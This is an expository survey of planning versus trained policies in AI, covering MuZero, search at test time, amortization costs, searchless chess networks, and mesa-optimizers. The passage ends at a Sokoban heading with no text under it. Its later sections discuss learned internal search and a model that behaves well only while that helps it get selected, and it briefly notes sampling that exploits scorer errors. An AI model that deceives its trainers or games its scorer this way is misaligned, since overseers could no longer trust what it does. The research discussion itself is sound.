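Planning was more useful while MuZero was learning. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the search and trained the same network for the same number of steps with a standard method for learning directly from rewards. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The network could learn from the search even with six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions, although more simulations gave much better results.

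Extra search can also make up for limited experience. A version called MuZero Reanalyze searched old games again with the latest network to produce better training targets. After 200 million frames of play per game, its median score across 57 Atari games was 731% of a human tester's. The best earlier agent with the same amount of experience had reached 431%.

### Where the planning helped

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated three uses of search in MuZero. Search can supply the targets the network learns to imitate, choose actions during training (which changes what the agent experiences), and choose actions after training. They trained versions with different combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.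 On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero 100%.

| Search supplies targets | Search acts in training | Search acts after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from the two uses during training. Cheetah (a simulated running robot), Sokoban and Go gained more from the better targets, while the other five tasks gained more from the better experience. Searching after training added a further ten points or so, and was crucial in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum upright).

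The planning also didn't have to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, performance changed little in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, the agent still performed reasonably well, although it did better with deeper trees. In Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, deep trees made the agent worse. The number of simulations during training had a strong effect across the tasks. More simulations generally helped, but too many lowered the score in many tasks.

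Searching more after training had mixed effects. In the seven tasks other than Go, using search improved results by 7.4 percentage points compared with following the policy. But increasing the number of simulations per move from the usual 50 or fewer to 625 lowered the median by 4.7 points. Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

Errors in the value function help to explain why even a perfect model added so little. Hamrick and colleagues tried a simpler planner that expanded every action and took the one leading to the highest estimated value. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to compare every immediate option, but the planner did much worse than the policy alone, even with the exact simulator. The agent had rarely tried the unlikely actions during training, so its value estimates for them were unreliable,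 and the planner picked the actions whose values were most overestimated. Monte Carlo tree search avoids many of these mistakes because the policy keeps it close to familiar actions.

Planning didn't make up for a lack of training, either. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, search helped more, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

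The experiments compared agents after the same number of learning steps, and the versions that used less search also used less computation. The results show where search helped, but not whether it was the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Each agent learned a single task, usually in a predictable environment where it could see nearly everything. An agent that meets many unfamiliar tasks might benefit more from planning as it acts, if its model and value function are accurate on those tasks.

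### Planning with world models in 2025 and 2026

Some agents learn a model but use it only in training. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learns a world model and trains its policy on short sequences that the model generates. When acting, it follows the policy without looking ahead. This fits the finding that planning contributes most during learning.

Robotics researchers have also tried planning with much larger models when a robot acts. A world action model, adapted from a video-generation model, produces the robot's next actions along with predictions of the images and value that will follow. The robot can generate several candidate actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted value.

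Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, using the Cosmos Policy model on simulated kitchen tasks. They generated eight candidates in each of 263 situations, then replayed every candidate twice to see whether the robot went on to succeed. Picking the candidate with the highest predicted value led to a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than picking at random. One task, turning on a stove, accounted for much of the loss, but a slight loss remained without it.

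Better predictions might not have helped much. In 82% of the situations, all eight candidates had the same outcome, so choosing among them made no difference. Even a selector that used the replayed outcomes gained only an estimated 1.40 points over random choice, with an uncertainty range that included zero. However, two replays per candidate were too few to establish how much a perfect selector would gain. A selector might also gain more from a more varied set of candidates.

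The same study tested whether the model could work with less computation. Dropping the parts that represent predicted images and values removed 47.9% of the operations in each pass through the main network. But the robot's complete decision became only 1.15 times as fast, because more than half of the time was spent encoding and decoding images, which the change didn't speed up. Liu and colleagues also ran a small trial to see whether reducing two kinds of computation together has a different effect from reducing each separately. The effect was smaller than the noise, so they didn't run the full experiment. They call this part inconclusive and say explicitly that it is not a null result.

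They also found a rendering bug that silently corrupted the robot's camera images. It occurred much more often when the robot planned than when it followed its policy directly, so including the corrupted data could have made a simulator fault look like a weakness of planning. They compared the candidates using only data free of the bug.

Search can add little delay in self-driving software. Many driving systems propose a set of paths and use a learned scorer to pick one. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes TOAD, which searches for better paths around the system's first choice. It samples 64 variations of the car's acceleration and steering, keeps the eight with the highest scores from the learned scorer, and samples again around those. Five rounds raised the benchmark score of DrivoR, the strongest system it was applied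 to, from 54.6 to 56.3 on a test built from real driving. The search added only 1.9 milliseconds to about 103, because scoring a new path reuses the features already extracted from the camera images.

For a weaker system, iPad, the score rose from 34.7 to 49.8. Much of that gain came from DrivoR's scorer, since using it only to rank iPad's original paths gave 45.6. In another system, Hydra-MDP, ranking the original paths with DrivoR's scorer lowered the score from 40.9 to 37.3, while searching for new paths raised it to 49.7.

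The search worked only with a scorer that remained accurate on unfamiliar paths. When Xu and colleagues searched with two scorers trained to rank a fixed list of paths, DrivoR's score fell to 24.7 and 40.1. The search had found paths that these scorers overrated, much as the simple planner did in Sokoban. Stopping early and accepting a new path only if the original system also rated it higher brought the scores back to about 54 or 55, almost no better than without the search. Even with the accurate scorer, removing the penalty for straying from the first choice lowered DrivoR's score by 4.5 points on a validation set.

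A robot can also decide how much to plan in each situation. In *DIRECT*, Dao, Ganai and colleagues (2026) studied robots that divide an instruction into simple skills using a model that takes images and text (a vision-language model). On one benchmark, a version of Qwen3-VL that writes out its reasoning scored 48.3 on average and took 121 seconds per plan, while a version that answers directly scored 31.6 and took under 2 seconds. Yet the direct version did at least as well on 44% of the tasks. Dao and colleagues trained a small network to choose between the two versions from the camera image and the instruction. With this network, the system scored 47.5 and took an average of 82 seconds per plan.

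The saving depends on how often planning is worthwhile and how well the robot can predict when it will be. With Gemini-ER 1.6, a robotics model from Google, extended reasoning raised the planning time from 2.3 to 7.0 seconds but barely changed the average score, which was 62.6 with it and 62.9 without it. Deciding task by task whether to use extended reasoning gave a score of 63.9 in 4.7 seconds.

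## Amortization: storing the results of search in a trained network

In MuZero, search contributed most during training, when the network could learn from the search results. A designer can go further and remove search once training ends, so that the network answers each new case in a single pass. Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this amortized optimization and contrasts it with direct optimization, which runs a new search for every case.

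Write x for a case, such as a chess position, and y for an answer, such as a move. L(x, y) scores how bad the answer is. Direct optimization computes

y(x) = argmin over y of L(x, y)

each time a case arises. Amortized optimization returns f_φ(x), where f_φ is usually a neural network with parameters φ. Training chooses the parameters once, from a collection D of cases with good answers:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average of ℓ(f_φ(x), y) over the pairs (x, y) in D.

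Here ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the good one. Once trained, the network no longer needs L, since it doesn't compare options.

Amortization can save a lot of time. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the example of a system that describes each image of a handwritten digit with a few numbers. Finding the best descriptions for 1,024 images from scratch took about 8 seconds. A trained network produced equally good ones in 0.4 milliseconds, which Amos reports as a 25,000-fold speed-up (the times are rounded).

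### How many uses repay the training

Suppose training takes C_train operations, one search takes c_search, and one pass through the network takes c_policy. Searching for n cases takes n × c_search operations, while training a network and using it n times takes C_train + n × c_policy. The two totals are equal at

n* = C_train / (c_search − c_policy).

With 10²¹ operations for training, 10¹⁵ per search and 10¹² per pass, n* is about 1,001,000 uses. Making the network's passes free would lower this by only 0.1%, because a pass takes a thousandth as many operations as a search. Some applications can reach a million uses quickly. NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite measures about a million light spectra a day, according to *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024), and each one poses the same kind of problem.

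C_train must include the computation used to produce the training answers. If the network learns from m searches, and each takes as much computation as the searches it will replace, the answers alone take m × c_search. The network must then handle more than m new cases to break even. For *ML-Agent* (2025), a language-model agent trained to do machine-learning tasks, collecting expert examples accounted for $214 of the $323 spent before use. The agent typically needed a few thousand runs to repay the total.

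The break-even point also depends on how accurate the network has to be. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026) describes a network that estimates the properties of pairs of stars from gravitational-wave data, one window of data at a time. Training it on the narrower of two frequency bands takes 32 hours, so it breaks even at 32 windows if the usual sampling method takes an hour per window. Stopping after 2.5 hours would lower that to three windows, but the network's uncertainty ranges for the signals' frequencies would then be 1.2 to 4.0 times as wide as the sampling method's, instead of 1.1 to 1.5 times.

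The advantage of amortization can be small for easy problems. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) reports a test in which training a network took 38.85 minutes, while direct sampling handled 500 graphs in 33 minutes, or about 4 seconds each. The network would therefore have to process at least 590 graphs to make up for its training time, and its estimates of one quantity were less reliable than those from direct sampling.

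### Gaps, unfamiliar cases and the source of answers

A trained function can be less accurate than a search. Suppose, for example, that the best answer to a case x is x², and the training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the function can only be a straight line, the best fit is f(x) = x − 1/6. For x = 0.5, it returns 0.33 instead of 0.25. More training data wouldn't help, because no other line has a smaller average squared error. For x = 3, far outside the training range, it returns 2.83 instead of 9.

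The error at x = 0.5 is an amortization gap, the difference between the trained function's answer and the best available answer for the same case. Statisticians define it for problems where the answer is a probability distribution. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the total error into two parts:

KL(q_φ ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [KL(q_φ ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p)].

KL measures the mismatch between two distributions, and p is the true one. The system can output only simple distributions, such as bell curves. Of these, q* is the best for the given case and q_φ is the one the network produces. Even a perfect search among the simple distributions would leave a mismatch of KL(q* ‖ p), so only the term in brackets is due to amortization.

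*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both parts of the error. For images of handwritten digits, each part was about half of the total. The amortization gap made up more than half for pictures of clothing and well over half for small colour photographs. A bigger network reduced the error, mainly by shrinking the amortization gap.

The error at x = 3 is harder to fix, because nothing in the training data shows how the curve continues. Millidge argues that a planner with enough compute can work out how to act well in a new situation, whereas a trained function depends entirely on how well it generalizes. For example, Pal and Jagannathan (2026) note in *VROOM-SBI* that an earlier network for analysing radio telescope data worked only on one fixed set of frequencies, so astronomers who changed the set had to retrain it and lost the benefit of the original training.

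Training on D also requires a way to get the good answers it contains. Pal and Jagannathan could avoid searching for them because their problem is easy to simulate in reverse. They picked the properties of a radio source first and then simulated the signal it would produce, which gave them about 4 million solved examples for their simplest model. The resulting network is about 500 times as fast as the classical fitting method, which takes minutes per pixel. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) instead trains on the objective itself, adjusting φ to reduce the average of L(x, f_φ(x)). This requires no solved examples, but L must have usable gradients. Reinforcement learning can work from rewards alone, though its gradient estimates are noisy. AlphaZero gets its examples from its own search.

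### Chess without search

Chess is a demanding test of amortization because nearly every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor more than 24 years. They trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best, without looking at any replies.

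The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299, while the Stockfish version that supplied its training data was rated 2711. At that difference, the network would score about 9% against that version of Stockfish. It also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing any, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

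This network probably didn't save any computation. It uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to choose a move. Stockfish spends about 1.5 seconds on all the moves in a position, which is 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations if a processor performs 10¹¹ per second. On that assumption, c_policy is greater than c_search, so no number of moves would make up for the computation used in training. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to learn whether a network could approximate the search at all, and they say theirs is too slow to be practical.

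In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a Transformer around the geometry of the board and trained it to imitate the search of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Their network has a rating of 2374 and chooses a move in a single pass of 7.6 × 10⁹ operations, about a fiftieth of the number the earlier network needs. They also avoided having to compute new training examples by reusing games from an earlier Leela training run, in which the search had examined 600 positions per move. Their early experiments suggested that the strength of the program being imitated matters far more than the kind of network it uses.

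The better network also added more than 100 rating points to the full Leela program, which still searches, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in several major computer tournaments. A designer who wants the strongest possible play therefore still has a reason to search.

The single-pass network does worst on positions with long solutions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested it on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of those with mate in one move, 77% with mate in four and 58% with mate in five. The paper gives two reasons why imitating a search is poor training for playing without one. First, the number of times the search visited a move is only a rough guide to how good the move is for a player who can't search afterwards. Second, the training games were played with search, so they contain few of the positions that the network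 reaches through its own mistakes.

Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the network further by letting it play against itself without search. Accuracy on mates in four rose to about 81%, but the best version gained only about 17 rating points, and some of that gain may be luck because this version was the best of many. The gains on puzzles came from near misses, where the network had already given the winning move a substantial probability. Training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy by three percentage points but lowered playing strength by 258 rating points.

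Searchless networks lose more playing strength under unfamiliar rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own searchless network on Stockfish's choices and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Yet 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, so it could still apply what it had learned about how pieces move, even though much of its strategy no longer worked.

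The network's rating against people online was about the same in Chess960 as in standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on remembered openings and patterns, so shuffling the starting pieces makes both sides play worse.

### Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

The simplest direct search with a language model is to generate several answers and keep a good one. Rejection sampling generates answers until one passes a test, while best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning amortizes this search by adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become likely on the first attempt.

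Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 10% of the time and a program can check the answers. Rejection sampling then needs ten attempts on average. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 50%, the average falls to two, which saves eight attempts per problem. If each attempt takes 10¹⁵ operations and the training takes 10²¹, the saved attempts offset the training computation after 125,000 problems.

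Sampling requires no training and works with almost any model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that drawing more samples also makes it easier to find answers that exploit errors in the scorer. The two methods can be combined by training a model to imitate the answers that sampling selects. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of this makes the model only as good as best-of-N sampling from the original model, so further improvement takes more rounds. Alternatively, the model can be trained for repeated sampling. It then learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, because a varied set is more likely to contain a success.

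Ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce that variety. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time before training, then solve one 50% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time afterward. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 10% to 25%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the average is almost 100% for the original model and only about 53% for the trained one, which still nearly always fails on the second problem.

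*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original models overtook the trained ones on several mathematics benchmarks once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training the language model Qwen3-14B raised its success rate for single attempts by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate for 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) explains the effect by modelling training as only shifting probability among strategies that the original model already has.

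The reversal doesn't always occur. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of programs. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% and its starting model 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and missed only one that the starting model solved. Earlier work found that long training adds the most new solutions where the starting model is weak, which may explain why the reversal didn't occur here.

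*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 models trained with reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the allowed length or from more reliably solving problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. For models that already reason well, reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to reduce the need for repeated sampling, as amortization should.

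Amortization can also work without changing the weights. In *Amortized Latent Steering*, Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues replaced a per-question search for better internal activations with one precomputed adjustment. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations in successful and unsuccessful answers, then nudged the activations in that direction when they drifted away from it. On mathematics problems, this was two to five times as fast as the methods that search for each question.

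### Is a changeable goal expensive?

A planner has separate parts for predicting consequences and for ranking them, so replacing the ranking gives it a new goal without changing its model of the world. A trained policy has no separate part for the goal, because training has mixed the goal into all of its weights. *Orthogonality is expensive*, also by Millidge, concludes that the planner's flexibility makes it much less efficient, because it must search at every step and keep information that is useless for its current goal but might matter for another. A policy trained for one goal can drop that information and needs far less computation per action, but it may behave badly if the goal changes.

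The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Commenters objected that the thesis is about what is possible, and needing a lot of computation doesn't make something impossible. Millidge accepts that designers can build a system for any goal, and argues only about systems that can switch between arbitrary goals while running.

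If every goal needs its own network, and each network takes 10²¹ operations to train, the break-even formula gives about a million uses per goal before training matches searching in total computation. With 1,000 goals and 10,000 uses of each, searching takes 10²² operations in total, while training separate networks takes 10²⁴.

A trained policy need not be tied to a single goal, because a network can take the goal as an input. Its answer is then f_φ(x, g), where g describes the goal, and one round of training covers many goals. In a language model, the prompt describes the goal, so the same weights can summarize a contract or argue against it without a planner or new training.

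The flexibility still takes computation, mostly in training, and the amount depends on how much the goals have in common. Chess programs that imitate people at different skill levels provide a rough test, since the player's rating changes which move the program should predict, although a rating isn't a goal in the full sense. An early system, Maia, used a separate network for each range of ratings. Monroe and colleagues list it at 92 million parameters and report that it predicted 51.6% of human moves. Its successor Maia-2, a single network that takes the rating as an input, predicted 52.0% with 23 million parameters. The flexible design was smaller and slightly more accurate, presumably because most of what the network has to learn is the same at every skill level.

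A prompted model's range of goals has limits. One commenter on the essay suggested that such models can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which includes most goals a person might have. The commenter thought this was truest before reinforcement learning on outcomes, but guessed that some of the flexibility survives it. Narrow training can quickly damage a broader ability, as it did in the chess network that lost 258 rating points after training on puzzles.

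Planners are also less flexible in practice than the essay describes. Stockfish can't play Horde, because it has no way to represent Black's goal of capturing every pawn, so Mészáros and colleagues used a modified version. AlphaZero's search relies on a policy and a value function that it learned for winning. If a programmer changed its goal to losing as fast as possible, both would steer the search toward the wrong moves, and AlphaZero would have to relearn them or search far more widely. A planner that stores results to stay fast therefore partly depends on one goal, as a policy does. Its advantage over a policy is largest for goals unlike anything in the training data, provided it has an accurate model and enough compute to search without much guidance.

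### Letting a policy propose and a search refine

A trained network can supply a quick first answer, which a search then improves. Amos calls such designs semi-amortized because they still evaluate the objective when in use. In the example with x², suppose each step of the search halves the remaining error. For x = 1, a search that starts from zero needs seven steps to get within 0.01 of the best answer, and one that starts from the line's answer needs five. For x = 3, the line's error is large and the line alone cannot correct it, but ten steps of search reduce it to less than 0.01.

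Saving two steps out of seven is a small gain, but a good first guess saves far more when the search has to choose among branches. For example, the policy cut a six-move chess search from 729 million lines to 729.

A system can also search only when the quick answer looks unreliable. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes a procedure for statistical problems that runs diagnostic tests on a trained network's answer. If the answer fails, the procedure tries to correct it by reweighting the network's samples. If that also fails, it runs a slower sampling method, starting from the network's samples. With the numbers used earlier, searching in 5% of cases takes an average of about 5 × 10¹³ operations per case, a twentieth of what searching every time would take. The tests must catch most of the bad answers, though, and they add some computation.

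The refined answers can then serve as new training data. In *Refinement-Based Flow Policy Optimization* (2026), a policy proposes an action, and a short sampling procedure moves it toward actions with a higher estimated value. The policy learns to produce the refined action directly, so the next refinement starts from a better proposal. The loop resembles AlphaZero's, but it works with continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, where a program can't list every option. The loop depends on accurate value estimates, since a policy that learns from overrated actions will repeat them without any further search.

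## When training produces a model that searches

In the designs described so far, a programmer decided where to put the search. Training might also produce a network that searches internally, since gradient descent keeps whatever computation lowers the error, and an internal search might lower it on many tasks. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named such a model a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. By their definition, a mesa-optimizer searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Good results alone don't make a system a mesa-optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because a human designer already searched for a design that works.

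Training a mesa-optimizer is a nested search, with gradient descent as the outer search and the model's own search as the inner one. The two searches can have different objectives. If all the doors in the training mazes are red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to search for red things.

### Dividing the work between training and the model

Hubinger and colleagues used a toy model to ask when training would produce a search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates, so picking the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Bits that go into habits have to be divided among the N situations. Bits that go into building a search procedure help everywhere, because the procedure works out an answer in whichever situation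 arises. If it takes f(p) bits of training to build a search that supplies p bits each time it runs, every situation receives

p + (P − f(p))/N

bits in total. The model assumes that training finds the p that makes this sum largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(p) = N, so another bit of search is worth building as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training. If the budget runs out before that point, all of it goes to search.

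For example, let P = 10,000 and f(p) = p², so that the best p is N/2 where the budget allows.

| Situations (N) | Bits from search (p) | Bits from habits | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With N = 1,000 situations, the formula gives p = 500, but building that search would take 250,000 bits, which is over budget. The search is therefore limited to p = 100 bits, and building it uses the whole budget. The same limit applies for any N of 200 or more.

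Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the result with evolution. Plants respond to their surroundings in simple ways that evolution had to tune for many environments at once, while animals with nervous systems can work out a response to their current situation.

### What the toy model leaves out

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that situations have nothing in common. Suppose a tenth of the tuning is useful in every situation. With N = 1,000, each situation receives about 1,006 bits from habits and only 5 from search, almost as if there were ten situations. Real tasks have a lot in common. For example, a language model that has learned grammar can use it in every conversation.

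The best design also depends on the shape of f. If every bit of search took 150 bits of training to build, the best design would be all habits for N = 100 and all search for N = 1,000, and no value of N would favour a mixture. The model also treats f as independent of N, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. This is reasonable for the search procedure but less so for the predictions and values it needs, which an agent may have to learn separately for each kind of situation.

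The formula leaves out the computation needed to run the search. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, subtracts λ bits for each bit of search to account for this. Training then maximizes (1 − λ)p + (P − f(p))/N, and the condition becomes f′(p) = N(1 − λ). With N = 100 and λ = 0.5, p falls from 50 to 25, and the contribution of habits rises from 75 bits to 93.75. Once λ reaches 1, the optimal amount of search is zero in any environment.

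Assuming a constant λ still favours search, because each extra bit doubles the computation needed to try candidates one by one. Ten bits require about a thousand candidates, and fifty require about 10¹⁵. If trying each candidate counts as a millionth of a bit, the best p is 19.7 for N = 100, 20.4 for N = 1,000 and 20.5 for N = 1,000,000. So even in an extremely varied environment, the search stops at about 1.4 million candidates. It can go further only if learned habits direct it to good candidates, as AlphaZero's policy does. Habits and search then make each other more useful, whereas in the toy model they compete for the same budget.

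Training may also fail to find the best division. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that mostly have to lower the error, and a partly formed search procedure may not lower it at all. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. They expect a mesa-optimizer to be easier to reach in larger networks, because larger networks can represent more algorithms.

### Short descriptions and fast computations

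Training that favours simple models can favour search even when the model faces only one situation. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long maze. If the route passes 100,000 junctions with two exits each, storing it takes 100,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze might be 500 characters long, or 4,000 bits. Training that favours short descriptions would therefore favour the program, even though the program only has to solve one maze.

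Penalizing running time has the opposite effect. The stored route gives the next turn immediately, while the program has to explore dead ends first, so the penalty favours working out the route during training and storing the result, which is called amortization.

Neural network training somewhat favours simple functions, but the network doesn't need to have a short description, because gradient descent sets each weight directly. Evolution could specify a brain only through a much smaller genome, and Hubinger and colleagues think this put more pressure on evolution to produce a general search procedure.

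They also consider the extreme case of favouring speed, using Boolean circuits, which are sets of simple logic gates connected without loops. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is that a search does work on candidates it rejects, and a minimal circuit would leave that work out and have the answers built in.

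The essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gives a counterargument based on meta-learning. Suppose the task is to classify an image using whatever training data comes with it. There are too many possible datasets to store an answer for each, so the fastest method may be to train a model on the data. The minimal circuit would then contain a learning process that searches over models. Selecting the circuit for speed doesn't ensure that the models it finds are fast, and one of them could be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well only while that helps it get selected.

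A commenter asked why the circuit wouldn't have the right policy built in for each task. Engineers train image classifiers because they can't write down the direct program, but a minimal circuit is by definition the best one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. The essay's author replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, for which it is hard to imagine anything much faster than gradient descent. A table of answers would be far too large, because if 20 numbers of 16 bits each describe the function, there are 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, possible functions. The commenter accepted this but still expected the fastest circuit to combine very good heuristics instead of running a general search.

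The two sides disagree about whether the minimal circuit for a set of tasks searches, and the essay's formal proof doesn't settle this. As another commenter pointed out, the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that if the circuit is deceptive on one of the tasks, then there is a single combined task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

Training does not select for minimal circuits. Engineers fix the number of layers in advance, and a pass through the network takes about the same time whatever the weights compute. A search therefore adds no running time if it fits into the available layers and is impossible otherwise. In the extension above, λ is zero up to some depth and infinite beyond it.

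### How many steps fit into one pass

Many searches have steps that must happen in order. A planner can't evaluate its third move until it has computed the position that the first two lead to. A network can evaluate many options in parallel in one layer, but a step that needs the result of the previous step must happen in a later layer. A Transformer with 15 layers can therefore carry out at most a few dozen dependent steps before it produces an output.

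In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the length of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using a polynomial number of gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs.

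Tracking five numbered cups as someone swaps them is probably outside this class. An earlier theorem by David Barrington implies that no circuit of this kind can follow arbitrarily long sequences of swaps unless TC⁰ equals a larger class, NC¹, and most researchers believe the two differ. If they do, a network with a fixed number of layers eventually fails as the sequences get longer, even if it gets moderately wider. A big enough network can still handle any given length.

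Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's the Plan?* that a language model could do a simple, heuristic kind of planning, as people do when they speak, even if it can't do principled reasoning by itself. Some critics have concluded that language models cannot plan. The paper quotes an argument that a system which takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning by itself.

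The limit also applies only to a single pass, since each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer. A 15-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 15,000 layers in sequence. To follow the cups, it only has to write down their order after each swap. But each token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a Transformer that can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can in polynomial time. A logarithmic number of tokens adds only a little to what a single pass can do. In the same year, Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma proved that a Transformer of constant depth can use T written steps to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can, by computing the circuit one gate at a time.

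These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Writing out the steps also does not shrink a large search. A model that examined all 729 million lines of a six-move chess search in text would have to write at least 729 million tokens. Reasoning models depend on written steps, but they have to be selective about which ones they write.

Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour mesa-optimizers because a model that can save intermediate results has more time to finish its search. A recurrent network saves them without writing text, by passing its internal state from one step to the next.

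### Look-ahead in a chess network

To find out whether a trained network searches, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact, such as a future move, from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the output changes. Even if it does, the network may only have learned what usually comes later in such a situation, whereas search requires comparing where at least two options lead.

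*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela Chess Zero network that picks a move in one pass, with the external search turned off. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about the player's second move in the activations for the square where the moved piece would land.

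They altered one piece in each position and copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original. Doing this in the tenth layer for the landing square of the player's second move typically reduced the odds of the right first move enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. For most other squares, even the largest effect was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. They also found a connection that carries information from the second move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting this one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

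The network therefore stores a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, so their experiments show look-ahead but not search. They also chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same kind of network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and reported evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

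A network can find a good move internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers favoured safer moves, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of them.

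In 97% of them, the network valued the position after the right move more highly than the position after the move it played. A mesa-optimizer that ranked moves by predicted value would have picked the right one. In this network, look-ahead is one influence on the choice of move, and learned habits can override it.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

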